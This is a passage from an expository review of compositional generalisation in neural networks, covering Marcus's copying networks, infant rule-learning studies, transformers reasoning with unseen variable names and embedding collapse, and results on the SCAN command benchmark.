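Marcus generalised the result by describing each input as a list of features with two possible values. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the whole list did not. If the network trains on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside the space because each position has held a 1, but 110 is outside it because the third position has never held a 0.

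This is an early form of the contrast between new combinations and new atoms, where the atoms are feature values. Marcus claimed that the networks of his day could not extend a rule such as copying outside the training space, but accepted that they often generalise inside it. One of his examples was Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network, which learned facts such as that Penny is the mother of Victoria. After training on 100 of 104 facts, it got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. But a new family member would need a new unit, and the network would have learned nothing about that person.

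Whether an input lies inside the training space also depends on how the experimenter encodes it. A person sees an odd binary number as a new combination of the familiar digits 0 and 1, but Marcus's network has a separate unit for each digit position, so a 1 in the last place is a new atom. The same ambiguity arose when DataAlchemy put known letters into new positions.

Marcus found a similar failure in simple recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a trace of the earlier words. He trained one on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" and then gave it "a blicket is a". It failed to predict "blicket", predicting "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word in others. Marcus argued that training on 999 different words would not help with the thousandth, because each word's output unit has to learn separately.

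In some of Marcus's tests, the atom occurred in training, but not in the task being tested. In one, the recurrent network was also trained on "the bee sniffs the blicket", but it still couldn't complete "a blicket is a". In another, a network learned to copy all ten digits and then learned to reverse strings, using only even numbers. It failed to reverse odd ones. These are tests of new combinations with a gap in coverage, much like Hadley's tests of strong systematicity. For Marcus, each task has its own training space, so an item can be inside the space for copying and outside the space for reversal.

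### Attempts to get around the limit

One possible solution is to describe new items by familiar features. If a network encodes words by their sounds, letters or subword tokens, an unfamiliar word may contain nothing new. Marcus argued that this doesn't solve the problem in general, because some new items have new features, and because features can become ambiguous when a network has to give several answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. Switching on all four units could mean either Arthur and Victoria or Penny and Mike.

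Critics of Marcus's drafts suggested different designs. A network with one input and one output could copy a string digit by digit if a control device moved it along the string. The same weight would then handle every position, so a 1 at the end would not be new. Or a single unit could represent each possible input as a different number and pass that number on unchanged. Marcus accepted that both designs would work but said they implement symbol manipulation, since they copy a variable's contents, whatever they are. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same charge, but here the disagreement has a practical side, because both designs succeed by using one set of weights for many items.

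A transformer has some of this sharing built in, because it uses the same attention weights at every position. It therefore doesn't need a separate copying rule for each position, though it still needs a usable unembedding for any token it has to output. Marcus's equations therefore don't show that transformers must fail at copying, and a later proof shows that they can overcome his objection on some tasks.

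### Seven-month-old infants and the ABA pattern

Marcus's comparison between networks and people relied partly on informal tests with adults, who have had years of practice with rules. In 1999 he and three colleagues reported a study of seven-month-old infants. For two minutes, each infant heard 16 three-syllable "sentences" from a speech synthesiser, three times each. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti".

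All the syllables in the test were new. A loudspeaker behind a flashing light repeated a sequence such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", and the experimenters measured how long the infant looked at the light, up to 15 seconds. Infants often attend longer to something unexpected, so longer looking during the unfamiliar pattern would suggest that the infants had noticed the change. Each of the three experiments tested 16 infants.

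| Experiment | Patterns | Explanation the design was meant to exclude | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | Memory for particular syllables | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB | Memory for sequences of sound features | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
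| 3 | AAB and ABB | Noticing only that some syllable is doubled | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

The second experiment was needed because some training sentences in the first had the same sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants as the test sentences, so an infant could have recognised that sequence without learning a rule about whole syllables. Both patterns in the third experiment contained a doubled syllable, but an infant who listened only to the last two syllables could still have told them apart. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules about variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". In their simulations, simple recurrent networks could not distinguish the patterns in new syllables.

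The infants' task was easier than the copying task in one respect. They only had to recognise a pattern, whereas the network had to produce the new item, which requires a trained output. Also, "wo" and "fe" were not new to the infants in the way the tenth digit was new to the network, because the infants had heard seven months of speech and the experimenters controlled only the last few minutes of it.

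Modellers built on this second difference. In 1999, Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a recurrent network that first learned, from a large set of syllables, to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before. After training on one of the patterns, it could tell the two apart in new syllables. Marcus answered that the "same" or "different" signal used to train the network already contained the rule. An earlier extension of the recurrent network could transfer what it had learned from one artificial language to another with the same structure, but only after seeing acceptable sentences in the second language. The infants never received such examples. The dispute had shifted from whether a network can recognise the pattern to how much help it may have beforehand. Researchers have since found circuits for ABA patterns in large language models, which are trained without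 a "same" or "different" signal.

The finding about infants has become less secure. In *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to extend the study and then to replicate it closely. In 2022, a larger team led by Geambașu published a replication of the ABA and ABB comparison with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original recordings. The infants looked for about equally long whichever pattern they heard. Marcus's claim that people extend such patterns to new items from the first months of life now has much weaker support. His explanation of why his networks failed doesn't depend on the infants, since it follows from the networks' update rule.

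## Variables with names the model has never seen

Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, as long as the new name is used throughout. The same is true of the letters in a logical argument, so anyone who can follow "if A then B" can also follow "if mip then dap". Because the surrounding text determines the answer, variable names are a fair test of new atoms. Marcus's copying networks would fail such a test. Transformers can pass some versions, and how well they do depends largely on whether they only have to read the new name or also have to write it.

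### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, turned this kind of problem into a mathematical definition. A template is a string in which some places hold wildcards, written α, β and so on. Replacing each wildcard with a symbol, and different wildcards with different symbols, produces an example. Each template has a label, which is the right answer for all its examples. The simplest task has two templates:

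- αα, with the label +1 (same)
- αβ, with the label −1 (different)

The training data might contain AA and BB with the label +1, and AB and BA with the label −1. The test strings are then CC and CD, whose symbols never occur in training. Another pair of templates consists of two short programs that set α to 1 and β to −1, but one prints α and the other prints β. Some word problems also fit the definition, such as "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?"

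A model passes if it gives nearly the right number for every string that fits a template, including strings made entirely of new symbols. No string may fit two templates, since it would then have two right answers. In a second version of these tasks, the answer is a symbol instead of a number, such as "dog" for a program that prints "dog".

### Judging whether two symbols are the same

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, can't learn the same-or-different task for unseen symbols, however much data they are trained on. The proof covers networks that, like Marcus's, have a separate input unit for each symbol in each position. If C and D never occur in training, the units for "C in second place" and "D in second place" keep their random starting weights. Swapping these weights would turn the network's output for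 CC into its output for CD. Both sets of weights are drawn from the same distribution, so the outputs for CC and CD must be equal when averaged over many random starts.

If this average is a, the expected squared error is at least (a − 1)² on CC and (a + 1)² on CD. The larger of the two is never below 1, which is also the error of a network that always answers 0.

The proof depends on how the symbols enter the network. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave each symbol a random vector that was the same in both positions. It is then impossible to swap C and D in second place alone, and fully connected networks did learn to judge unseen pairs. Four hidden units are enough. If s(z) is the sum of the numbers in a vector z, they can compute

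$$f = |s(z_1 + z_2)| - c\,|s(z_1 - z_2)|$$

and answer "same" if f is positive. For two identical vectors, the second term is zero. For two different vectors, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan c, which is 50% for c = 1 and about 94% for c = 10. Networks whose internal representations changed a lot during training also needed far fewer symbols to learn the task than networks whose representations hardly changed. Some of Marcus's problem thus disappears as soon as a symbol has the same vector wherever it occurs, as it does in a transformer's embedding table.

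Attention adds a direct comparison between positions. Two different random embeddings have a dot product close to 0 if they are long enough, while the dot product of an embedding with itself is about 1. Comparing every position with every other gives one of two tables:

$$\text{AA, CC} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{AB, CD} \to \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table depends only on the template, so it is as useful for new symbols as for old ones. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers can learn any template task with numerical labels. They analyse an infinitely wide one-layer transformer and train only its last layer. The network's answer for a test string is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights come from a fixed measure of how similar any two strings are.

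In a fully connected network, this similarity measure depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC shares no symbols with AA or AB, so it is equally similar to both. The transformer's measure also depends on comparisons between symbols within each string, so CC has nearly the same similarities to the training strings as other αα strings do. Most of the proof shows that, for almost any setting of the network, these similarities differ enough between templates to tell them apart. The answer for CC then approaches the average label of the αα strings, which is +1.

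With probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), the error satisfies

$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

Here f̂(x) is the model's answer for a string x, f∗(z) is the label of its template z, and n is the number of training examples. C and c are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all symbols and templates, that a symbol fills one of the template's wildcards. With 100 equally common names, each name appears in 2% of the αβ strings, so ρ is 50 and the last square root is 0.14. With 10,000 names, the square root falls to 0.014. Training on more strings with the same 100 names reduces only the first term.

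The bound doesn't show how many names are enough in practice, because C could be large. The experiments don't settle this either. Transformers did better on unseen names as the training set grew, but the number of names grew along with the number of examples.

The transformers needed a lot of data for such simple tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues cut the amount about tenfold on several tasks with a small change to attention. An attention head normally scores a pair of positions with a learned matrix, $W_K W_Q^T$. They replaced it with $W_K W_Q^T + aI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is one trainable number per head. This adds the dot product of the two embeddings, multiplied by $a$, to the score, so the head can learn to favour positions with matching symbols, whatever the symbols are.

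### Copying an unseen symbol

The results are much worse when the answer is itself an unseen symbol. In the simplest such task, the template and the answer are both α, so a model might train on copying A, B and C and then have to copy D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that in a transformer with very large embeddings, the first steps of training reduce the loss on the training symbols but not on D.

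When the input is a single token, attention has no other tokens to weigh, so the network multiplies the token's embedding by a learned matrix M and compares the result with all the embeddings. Suppose A, B and D have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the model trains only on A and B. Training might produce an M that multiplies the first two numbers by 5 and the third by 0. With A or B as the input, that same symbol gets a score of 5, but with D as the input, every symbol gets a score of 0. Random embeddings with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so what the model learns about A and B barely affects D.

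The second one-parameter change fixes this by replacing $W_V W_O^T$, which determines what a head passes on, with $W_V W_O^T + bI$. The head can then pass on $b$ times the original embedding. Because all symbols share $b$, training on A and B also raises D's score from its own embedding.

The proof covers only the start of training in a network without feedforward layers, but the change also helped slightly on ordinary text. Putting both new parameters in every head added 288 weights to GPT-2's 117 million. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads in the standard pretrained GPT-2 already have matrices with strong diagonals, so ordinary training can apparently produce something similar.

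Longer training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies a recall task in which a sequence contains a trigger word followed by an output word. The trigger appears again at the end of the sequence, and the model has to repeat the output word. The vocabulary had 60 words, including five triggers and four output words. At test time, the output was a word that had served only as filler in training, so it was new in this role but not strictly a new atom.

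Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task for unseen output words. They also compared 13 models. The six whose matrices had the form used in the proof all succeeded on unseen outputs, while the six with ordinary trainable matrices all failed, although four of those had solved the basic training task. The remaining model could pass words on unchanged, but its attention was trained without constraints, and it failed too. Presumably, it had learned to attend to the four familiar output words instead of whatever followed the trigger. The embeddings were fixed and orthogonal, so the failure can't have come from untrained vectors.

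### Logic puzzles with 100 withheld names

A logic puzzle requires both skills, because the model has to apply rules to names and then write down what it has proved. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles with simple if-then rules. One puzzle might have the rules "if B then A" and "if A and B then C", the fact B, and the question whether C is true. The model lists B, applies the first rule to add A, applies the second to add C, and answers yes. If no rule adds anything new and the queried name is not on the list, the answer is no.

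Each puzzle had 5 to 20 names and up to 40 rules. The models had ten layers and 60 to 75 million weights, and they trained from scratch on a constant supply of new puzzles, about 12.8 million in all. Each name was a single token. (Names made up of several known tokens avoid untrained vectors but have other difficulties.) Lazić and colleagues used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different names across all the training puzzles. The vocabulary also contained 100 tokens that no training puzzle used. The test puzzles had familiar names throughout, a withheld token for the queried name only, or withheld tokens for all the names.

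The standard transformer did well with familiar names but failed if even one was unseen. In one puzzle, "enchanting" was a fact, and one rule was that "enchanting" implied the unseen name. The model miscopied the rule as "if enchanting then perfect" and added "perfect" to its facts. It then correctly used another rule to derive "silly" from "perfect", and answered "no". In another puzzle, the unseen name was one of the facts, but the model left it out of its list and again answered "no". Most errors were incorrect "no" answers like these. The DataAlchemy models had made similar mistakes with unfamiliar letters.

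### How the vectors of unseen tokens converge

A model that has learned never to write a token will have trouble copying it. Lazić and colleagues found that training also makes the unseen tokens' unembeddings almost identical, which they call collapse. Their models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so collapse makes the tokens hard to tell apart in the input too.

Suppose that tokens i and j are never the correct answer in training. Let W_i and W_j be their unembeddings, φ the network's final vector for a training example, and p_i and p_j the probabilities it gives the two tokens. Training also uses weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. One step of gradient descent gives

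$$W_i' = (1-\eta\lambda)W_i - \eta\,\overline{p_i\varphi}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and the bar stands for an average over the training examples. The first term shrinks the vector. The second moves it away from the final vectors, which makes the token less likely as an output. Token j follows the same equation, so the difference D = W_j − W_i becomes

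$$D' = (1-\eta\lambda)D - \eta\,\overline{(p_j-p_i)\varphi}$$

The two probabilities differ only because the two vectors do. By the mean value theorem, p_j − p_i equals φ·D times some number between p_i and p_j. If φ is never longer than r, and neither token ever gets a probability above p, the last term is therefore at most ηr²p times the length of D. This gives the lemma:

$$\|D'\| \le (1-\eta\lambda+\eta r^2p)\,\|D\|$$

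Once the model fits its training data well, p is close to zero. If r²p is less than λ, the factor in brackets is below one and the vectors move closer together at every step.

For example, let η and λ be 0.1, r be 1 and p be 0.01. The factor is 1 − 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.991. Two vectors that start at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 1.41 apart. After 100 steps, the distance is at most 0.57, and after 500 steps at most 0.015.

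The lemma is correct, but it can't explain the size of the effect in the experiments. They used a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.001, for which the formula guarantees a reduction of no more than 0.5% over all 50,000 steps. Even without weight decay, where the lemma guarantees no contraction, unseen tokens became much more alike than seen ones.

One likely reason is that the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight and so can turn small but steady pushes into sizeable steps. All unseen tokens get almost the same small push away from the final vectors, so they all move in the same direction. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both move by (0, 0, −4), they stay as far apart as before, but their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, rises from 0 to 0.94. The network rescales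 each vector before attention uses it, so attention receives vectors that differ little compared with what they have in common.

### Resetting embeddings during training

One possible remedy was already known, although nobody had connected it with collapse. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) had studied how well models handle unseen tokens at different stages of training. It tested versions of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, on sentences of the form "The … is …" with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. Early in training, a simple classifier could tell the noun from the adjective using the model's internal vectors, but by the end of training its accuracy had fallen to chance.

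Pythia 1.4B, a left-to-right language model, showed the same pattern on syllogisms such as "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …" when X was an unseen token. The answer was a familiar letter, so the model did not have to produce the new token. Even so, its accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance, while its accuracy with familiar tokens kept improving.

Anand and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. As training goes on, the embeddings store more information about each word, such as whether it is a noun, and the model relies less on context. They tried active forgetting, a method other researchers had developed to make it easier to add new languages to a model. It replaces all embeddings with new random ones at regular intervals, so the model can't rely on what they contain. In an artificial task with 10,000 words, where the model had to answer "dog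 is happy, dog" with "happy dog dog", resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps gave nearly perfect results on unseen words. With ordinary training, the model got none right by the end, and stronger weight decay barely helped.

Resetting the embeddings throughout training stops the model from keeping useful knowledge in them, so Anand and colleagues also tried resetting them only during the first part of training. In the artificial task, the models then memorised common words and still used context for rare and unseen ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, GPT-2 large, on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, using random vectors for about 10% of the tokens. Its accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with familiar letters went from 93.3% to 92.3%. The test compared only the probabilities of Y and Z, so 2% means the original model almost always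 gave more probability to Y, which merely repeats the first premise.

### What each remedy repairs

Lazić and colleagues tested resetting on the logic puzzles, along with two other remedies. One was to freeze the embeddings at their random starting values, which are nearly at right angles. The other was copy attention, a set of extra attention heads that pass on the original embeddings of earlier tokens:

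$$z_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,e_j, \qquad u_i = \text{norm}(h_i+z_i)\,E^T$$

Here e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, h_i is the network's usual final vector, and u_i contains the scores for the next token. If these heads attend only to "mip", they add its embedding to the final vector, which raises the score of "mip". This works much like the parameter b, except that the copying heads have their own attention weights, so they can attend to the name to copy while other heads work on the puzzle.

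| Embeddings during training | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with even one unseen name | Can handle one unseen name after training on enough names, but fails if all are unseen |
| Frozen | Handles unseen names | Does so more accurately or after training on fewer names |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Handles unseen names after training on enough names | Handles unseen names |
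| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Handles unseen names unless it trained on only 150 |

Copy attention makes unseen names easier for the model to write, but it doesn't stop their vectors from becoming alike. If only the queried name is unseen, this hardly matters, because its vector only has to differ from those of familiar names. If all the names are unseen, the model has to tell "mip" from "dap" when their vectors are nearly identical, and the training on 9,600 names didn't help it do this.

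Even with one unseen name, models with copy attention often succeeded only temporarily. Early in training, the models with 600, 2,400 and 9,600 names all handled such puzzles well, but only those with 9,600 names kept the ability. When resetting was temporary, the unseen names' vectors collapsed again after it stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but models with copy attention could still tell them apart. Collapse evidently makes the task harder but not impossible.

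Lazić and colleagues say that Anand's team did not consider tasks that require copying, which isn't quite right, since the model has to copy both words to answer "happy dog dog". It remains unclear why temporary resetting was enough for that task but not for the puzzles in a standard transformer. It is also unclear why freezing or resetting only the names' embeddings worked less well than doing it for all tokens.

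Freezing made predictions of ordinary web text considerably worse, so it isn't practical for a general language model. Copy attention slightly improved those predictions. A compromise is to freeze only part of each vector. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Gol, 2024) gave all variable names a common learned part, which marks them as variables, and a random part that distinguishes them. This improved results on unseen names in logic and copying tasks.

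Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, removed individual vectors for names. Their transformer processes the text in several parallel streams, one for each name. In the stream for "mip", one vector stands for "mip" and another stands for every other name. All streams use the same weights and share information by averaging, and the score for writing "mip" comes from its own stream. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the streams, so the model must give the same answer with the new names in place of the old. This consistency is mathematically guaranteed, but the answer may still be wrong, and the model may not be able to handle more names at once than its training examples contained.

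### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

The vocabularies of commercial models contain tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed automatic methods to find these tokens and identified them in many openly available models. They are also called glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled text. Some otherwise capable models give bizarre answers when asked to repeat one.

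Google's Gemma 3 models are convenient for studying variable names a model has never seen, because their vocabulary of 262,144 tokens includes 99 that the developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues compared these 99 with 100 randomly chosen tokens that the models did use.

| Gemma 3 model | Numbers per embedding | Mean cosine similarity, unused tokens | Mean cosine similarity, used tokens |
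|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,152 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 2,560 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 3,840 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27B | 5,376 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

These figures are for the versions that Google trained to follow instructions. The versions before that training show the same pattern, with values for unused tokens falling from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the largest. Even 0.29 is substantial, since independent random vectors would average close to 0 at any of these sizes.

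Lazić and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1B model on logic puzzles with 80 names. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the names were English adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The test puzzles used the same names as the fine-tuning puzzles, so this measures how quickly a model learns to use a new atom, not how well it handles one it has never seen.

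Collapse may explain the delay, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of a general lack of training on the unused tokens. The model had already seen adjectives and letters in a large amount of human text, where letters often serve as variable names. Giving the unused tokens fresh random vectors before fine-tuning would show how much each factor contributes to the delay.

### Unusable vectors or an unlearned rule

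The success of models with frozen embeddings is the best evidence that a standard transformer can learn a general rule from these puzzles. They had the same architecture as the models that failed and were trained on the same kind of puzzles, but they could reason with names they had never seen. The ordinary model's failure must therefore have something to do with its trainable embeddings.

Collapse of the unseen vectors can explain only part of the benefit of resetting. In the experiments by Anand and colleagues, the unseen tokens had fresh random vectors, which had not collapsed, and fully trained models still failed. The ordinary model apparently lacked more than usable vectors for the new names, because the rest of the network had come to depend on features that only trained embeddings have. Resets keep unseen vectors distinct, but they also force the model to learn a rule that works with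 arbitrary vectors.

The number of training names matters for the same reason. A model that sees only a few names can fit its data by learning a separate rule for each one. The recall models with four output words seem to have done this, and better vectors could not have helped them. With thousands of names, a general rule is easier to learn than separate ones, and more of the remaining failures come from reading and writing the new tokens.

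In DataAlchemy, the published examples of the unseen-letter test used only thirteen training letters, far fewer than the smallest set of names in the logic puzzles. The models' failure to shift unseen letters could therefore have either cause. Retraining the models with frozen embeddings, and with a few thousand symbols instead of thirteen letters, would help show which.

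## A verb learned only in isolation: the SCAN commands

Transformers trained on thousands of variable names learned a general rule for names more easily than those trained on a few. The same is true of verbs in SCAN, a small artificial language of navigation commands, though researchers took several years to discover this. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN to test whether a network that knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". The networks it tested almost never could, and many researchers took this as evidence that standard neural networks can't compose.

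### Thirteen words and 20,910 commands

A SCAN command such as "jump twice" has to be turned into a sequence of actions, here JUMP JUMP. The language has four verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump"), nine other words and six actions. If m(x) again stands for the correct output for x, u for one of the four verbs, and x and y for longer phrases, the main rules are:

- m(u left) = LTURN m(u)
- m(u opposite left) = LTURN LTURN m(u)
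- m(u around left) = LTURN m(u), four times over
- m(x twice) = m(x) m(x), and m(x thrice) = m(x) m(x) m(x)
- m(x and y) = m(x) m(y)
- m(x after y) = m(y) m(x)

"Right" works like "left", with RTURN in place of LTURN. "Turn left" means a single LTURN, and "turn around left" means four of them.

In the command "jump opposite left twice after walk", "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, and "twice" repeats that sequence. "After" puts the second half of the command first, so the answer is WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP LTURN LTURN JUMP.

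The grammar has no recursion, so the number of commands is finite. The four verbs combine with two directions to make eight phrases, and "turn left" and "turn right" bring the total to ten. Each of the ten also has a version with "opposite" and one with "around". Together with the bare verbs, that makes 4 + 10 + 20 = 34 phrases. Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. Either "and" or "after" can join any two of these, so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands in total.

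### Why "turn left" was easy and "jump" was not

Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, now known as splits. They tried 180 variants of a recurrent model in which one network reads the command word by word and another writes the actions. The table gives the best result for each split.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
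| Random | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and every command without that phrase | 1,208 combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and every command without that word | 7,706 combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |
| Length | 16,990 commands with up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |

The random split is in-distribution, and the networks did well on it with little training data. One network trained on 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right.

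The "turn left" and "jump" splits look like the same test, because in both the network sees a short command by itself in training and then has to use it in combinations. Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated command so often that it made up about 10% of training, because the networks did worse otherwise.

They attribute the difference to the outputs the network produces in training. A network trained without "turn left twice" still produces LTURN thousands of times, in many positions, because commands such as "walk left" and "run around left" require it. It produces JUMP only as the sole action of a one-word command, and all the other training examples teach it not to produce JUMP after LTURN, WALK or another JUMP.

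In the network's internal vectors for its input, "jump" was also far from the other verbs. Its nearest neighbour was "run", with a cosine similarity of only 0.15, whereas the nearest neighbours of "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65. When Lake and Baroni added a few combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had recognised "jump" as an ordinary verb would presumably have needed fewer examples.

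Success on "turn left" didn't look much like rule-following either. In a typical run, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command.

### Longer commands

The length split tests whether a network can write longer answers than any in its training data. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to write the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Another network improved only from 13.8% to 23.6%, so stopping too early can't fully explain the errors.

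The split also leaves one kind of phrase out of training. As *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out, a phrase like "walk around left thrice" produces 24 actions by itself, which is too many for any training command. About 80% of the test commands contain such a phrase. The networks have seen "walk around left twice" and "turn around left thrice", but never "around" and "thrice" together with a verb other than "turn". A low score may therefore reflect trouble with long answers, with this new combination, or with both.

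### Combinations of well-practised words

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, suggested that the "jump" test is more about quickly learning a useful embedding for a new word than about composition. They designed splits in which every word occurs in many training commands and only particular combinations are missing. They used one of the recurrent networks from the original study.

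| Withheld from training | Related commands in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | "Walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% |
| Any verb + "right" | "Jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% |
| Any verb + "opposite right" | "Jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% |
| Any verb + "around right" | "Jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% |

The network could easily put a familiar verb into a familiar frame. After training on "around right" with only one other verb, it used the phrase almost perfectly with "jump". But if "around right" never appeared in training, the network could not build the phrase from "around" and "right". In one error, it included a left turn in what should have been four right turns. It also failed on "run right", which is shorter than the "run opposite right" in its training data, so long answers aren't the only cause of failure.

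Loula and colleagues then added commands with "look around right" a few at a time. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 of these commands and was highest with 512. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about specific cases instead of inferring a rule.

This is better evidence of a failure to compose than the "jump" result, because every word appeared in combination with others during training. But SCAN has only two directions, so with "around right" withheld, the network had to learn how "around" applies to directions in general from "around left" alone. "Left" and "right" work the same way elsewhere in SCAN, so the intended answer is reasonable, but the training data are also consistent with treating "around left" as a fixed expression.

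### Adding verbs to the training data

The "jump" split has a similar weakness, since a network has only three other verbs from which to learn how verbs behave. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk", to the training set. They removed other examples to keep the set no larger than the original. "Jump" still occurred only by itself in training, and the test commands stayed the same.

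Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until standard transformers were nearly perfect. With enough verbs, the models reached high accuracy on about 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number. When ten verbs were isolated instead of one, alongside 100 ordinary verbs, the best transformer still got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. Accuracy was near zero with the original three verbs and nearly perfect with 100, whether the model saw "jump" alone or only in one longer command, such as "jump twice".

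The added verbs have to occur in combinations themselves. In one training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 combinations each, 30% in ten, and the rest in one. Models trained on it did badly despite its many verbs. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones, probably because they could memorise the commands. Results varied a lot between runs, especially with few verbs.

These experiments overturned the general conclusion that standard networks can't extend rules to a verb they know only from its definition. They don't show that the networks do this as readily as people, who wouldn't need dozens of verbs to do it.

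### Is "jump" a new atom?

By the definition used so far, "jump" is a known atom and "jump twice" is a new combination, like "two hens" in the toy language. But a model can learn very little about a word from a single context, so in some ways "jump" behaves like a new atom.

Patel and colleagues tested the role of the output by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK in both training and test commands. The word still occurred only in isolation, but its output appeared in many combinations during training, and a transformer trained on the original three verbs scored nearly 100%. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of the "turn left" result. But the test doesn't completely isolate the role of the output, because training may also give "jump" and "walk" similar embeddings now that they have the same output, which would make the input easier to handle too.

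In another experiment, Patel and colleagues first trained a transformer on 50 verbs, with 200 examples each, and then on the original SCAN data. The model did very badly on "jump" if all its weights could change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect if only the embeddings and the output layer could. The first stage had evidently taught the network a general rule for verbs, and the frozen network needed only suitable vectors to apply it to "jump". When all the weights could change, further training on three verbs apparently replaced the rule with something that worked only for those three.

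The failure on "jump" therefore has two causes, much like the failures on unseen variable names. The model has poor vectors for the new word, and the rule it learns is too narrow. Adding more verbs helps with both. Patel and colleagues found that the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as more verbs were added, and, as with the variable names, having more verbs favours a general rule.

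As with Marcus's even numbers, the network had learned a pattern that held in its training data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to such patterns in the training set, where JUMP never follows another action.

### Changing the network or the training signal

Ordinary design changes hardly help transformers with "jump". *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) compared small transformers that differed in size, in how they encoded position, and in whether they had a mechanism for copying from the input. None got more than 1.1% right on "jump" or 18.4% on the length split. Two-layer transformers in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) scored zero on "jump" under all four weight decay schedules.

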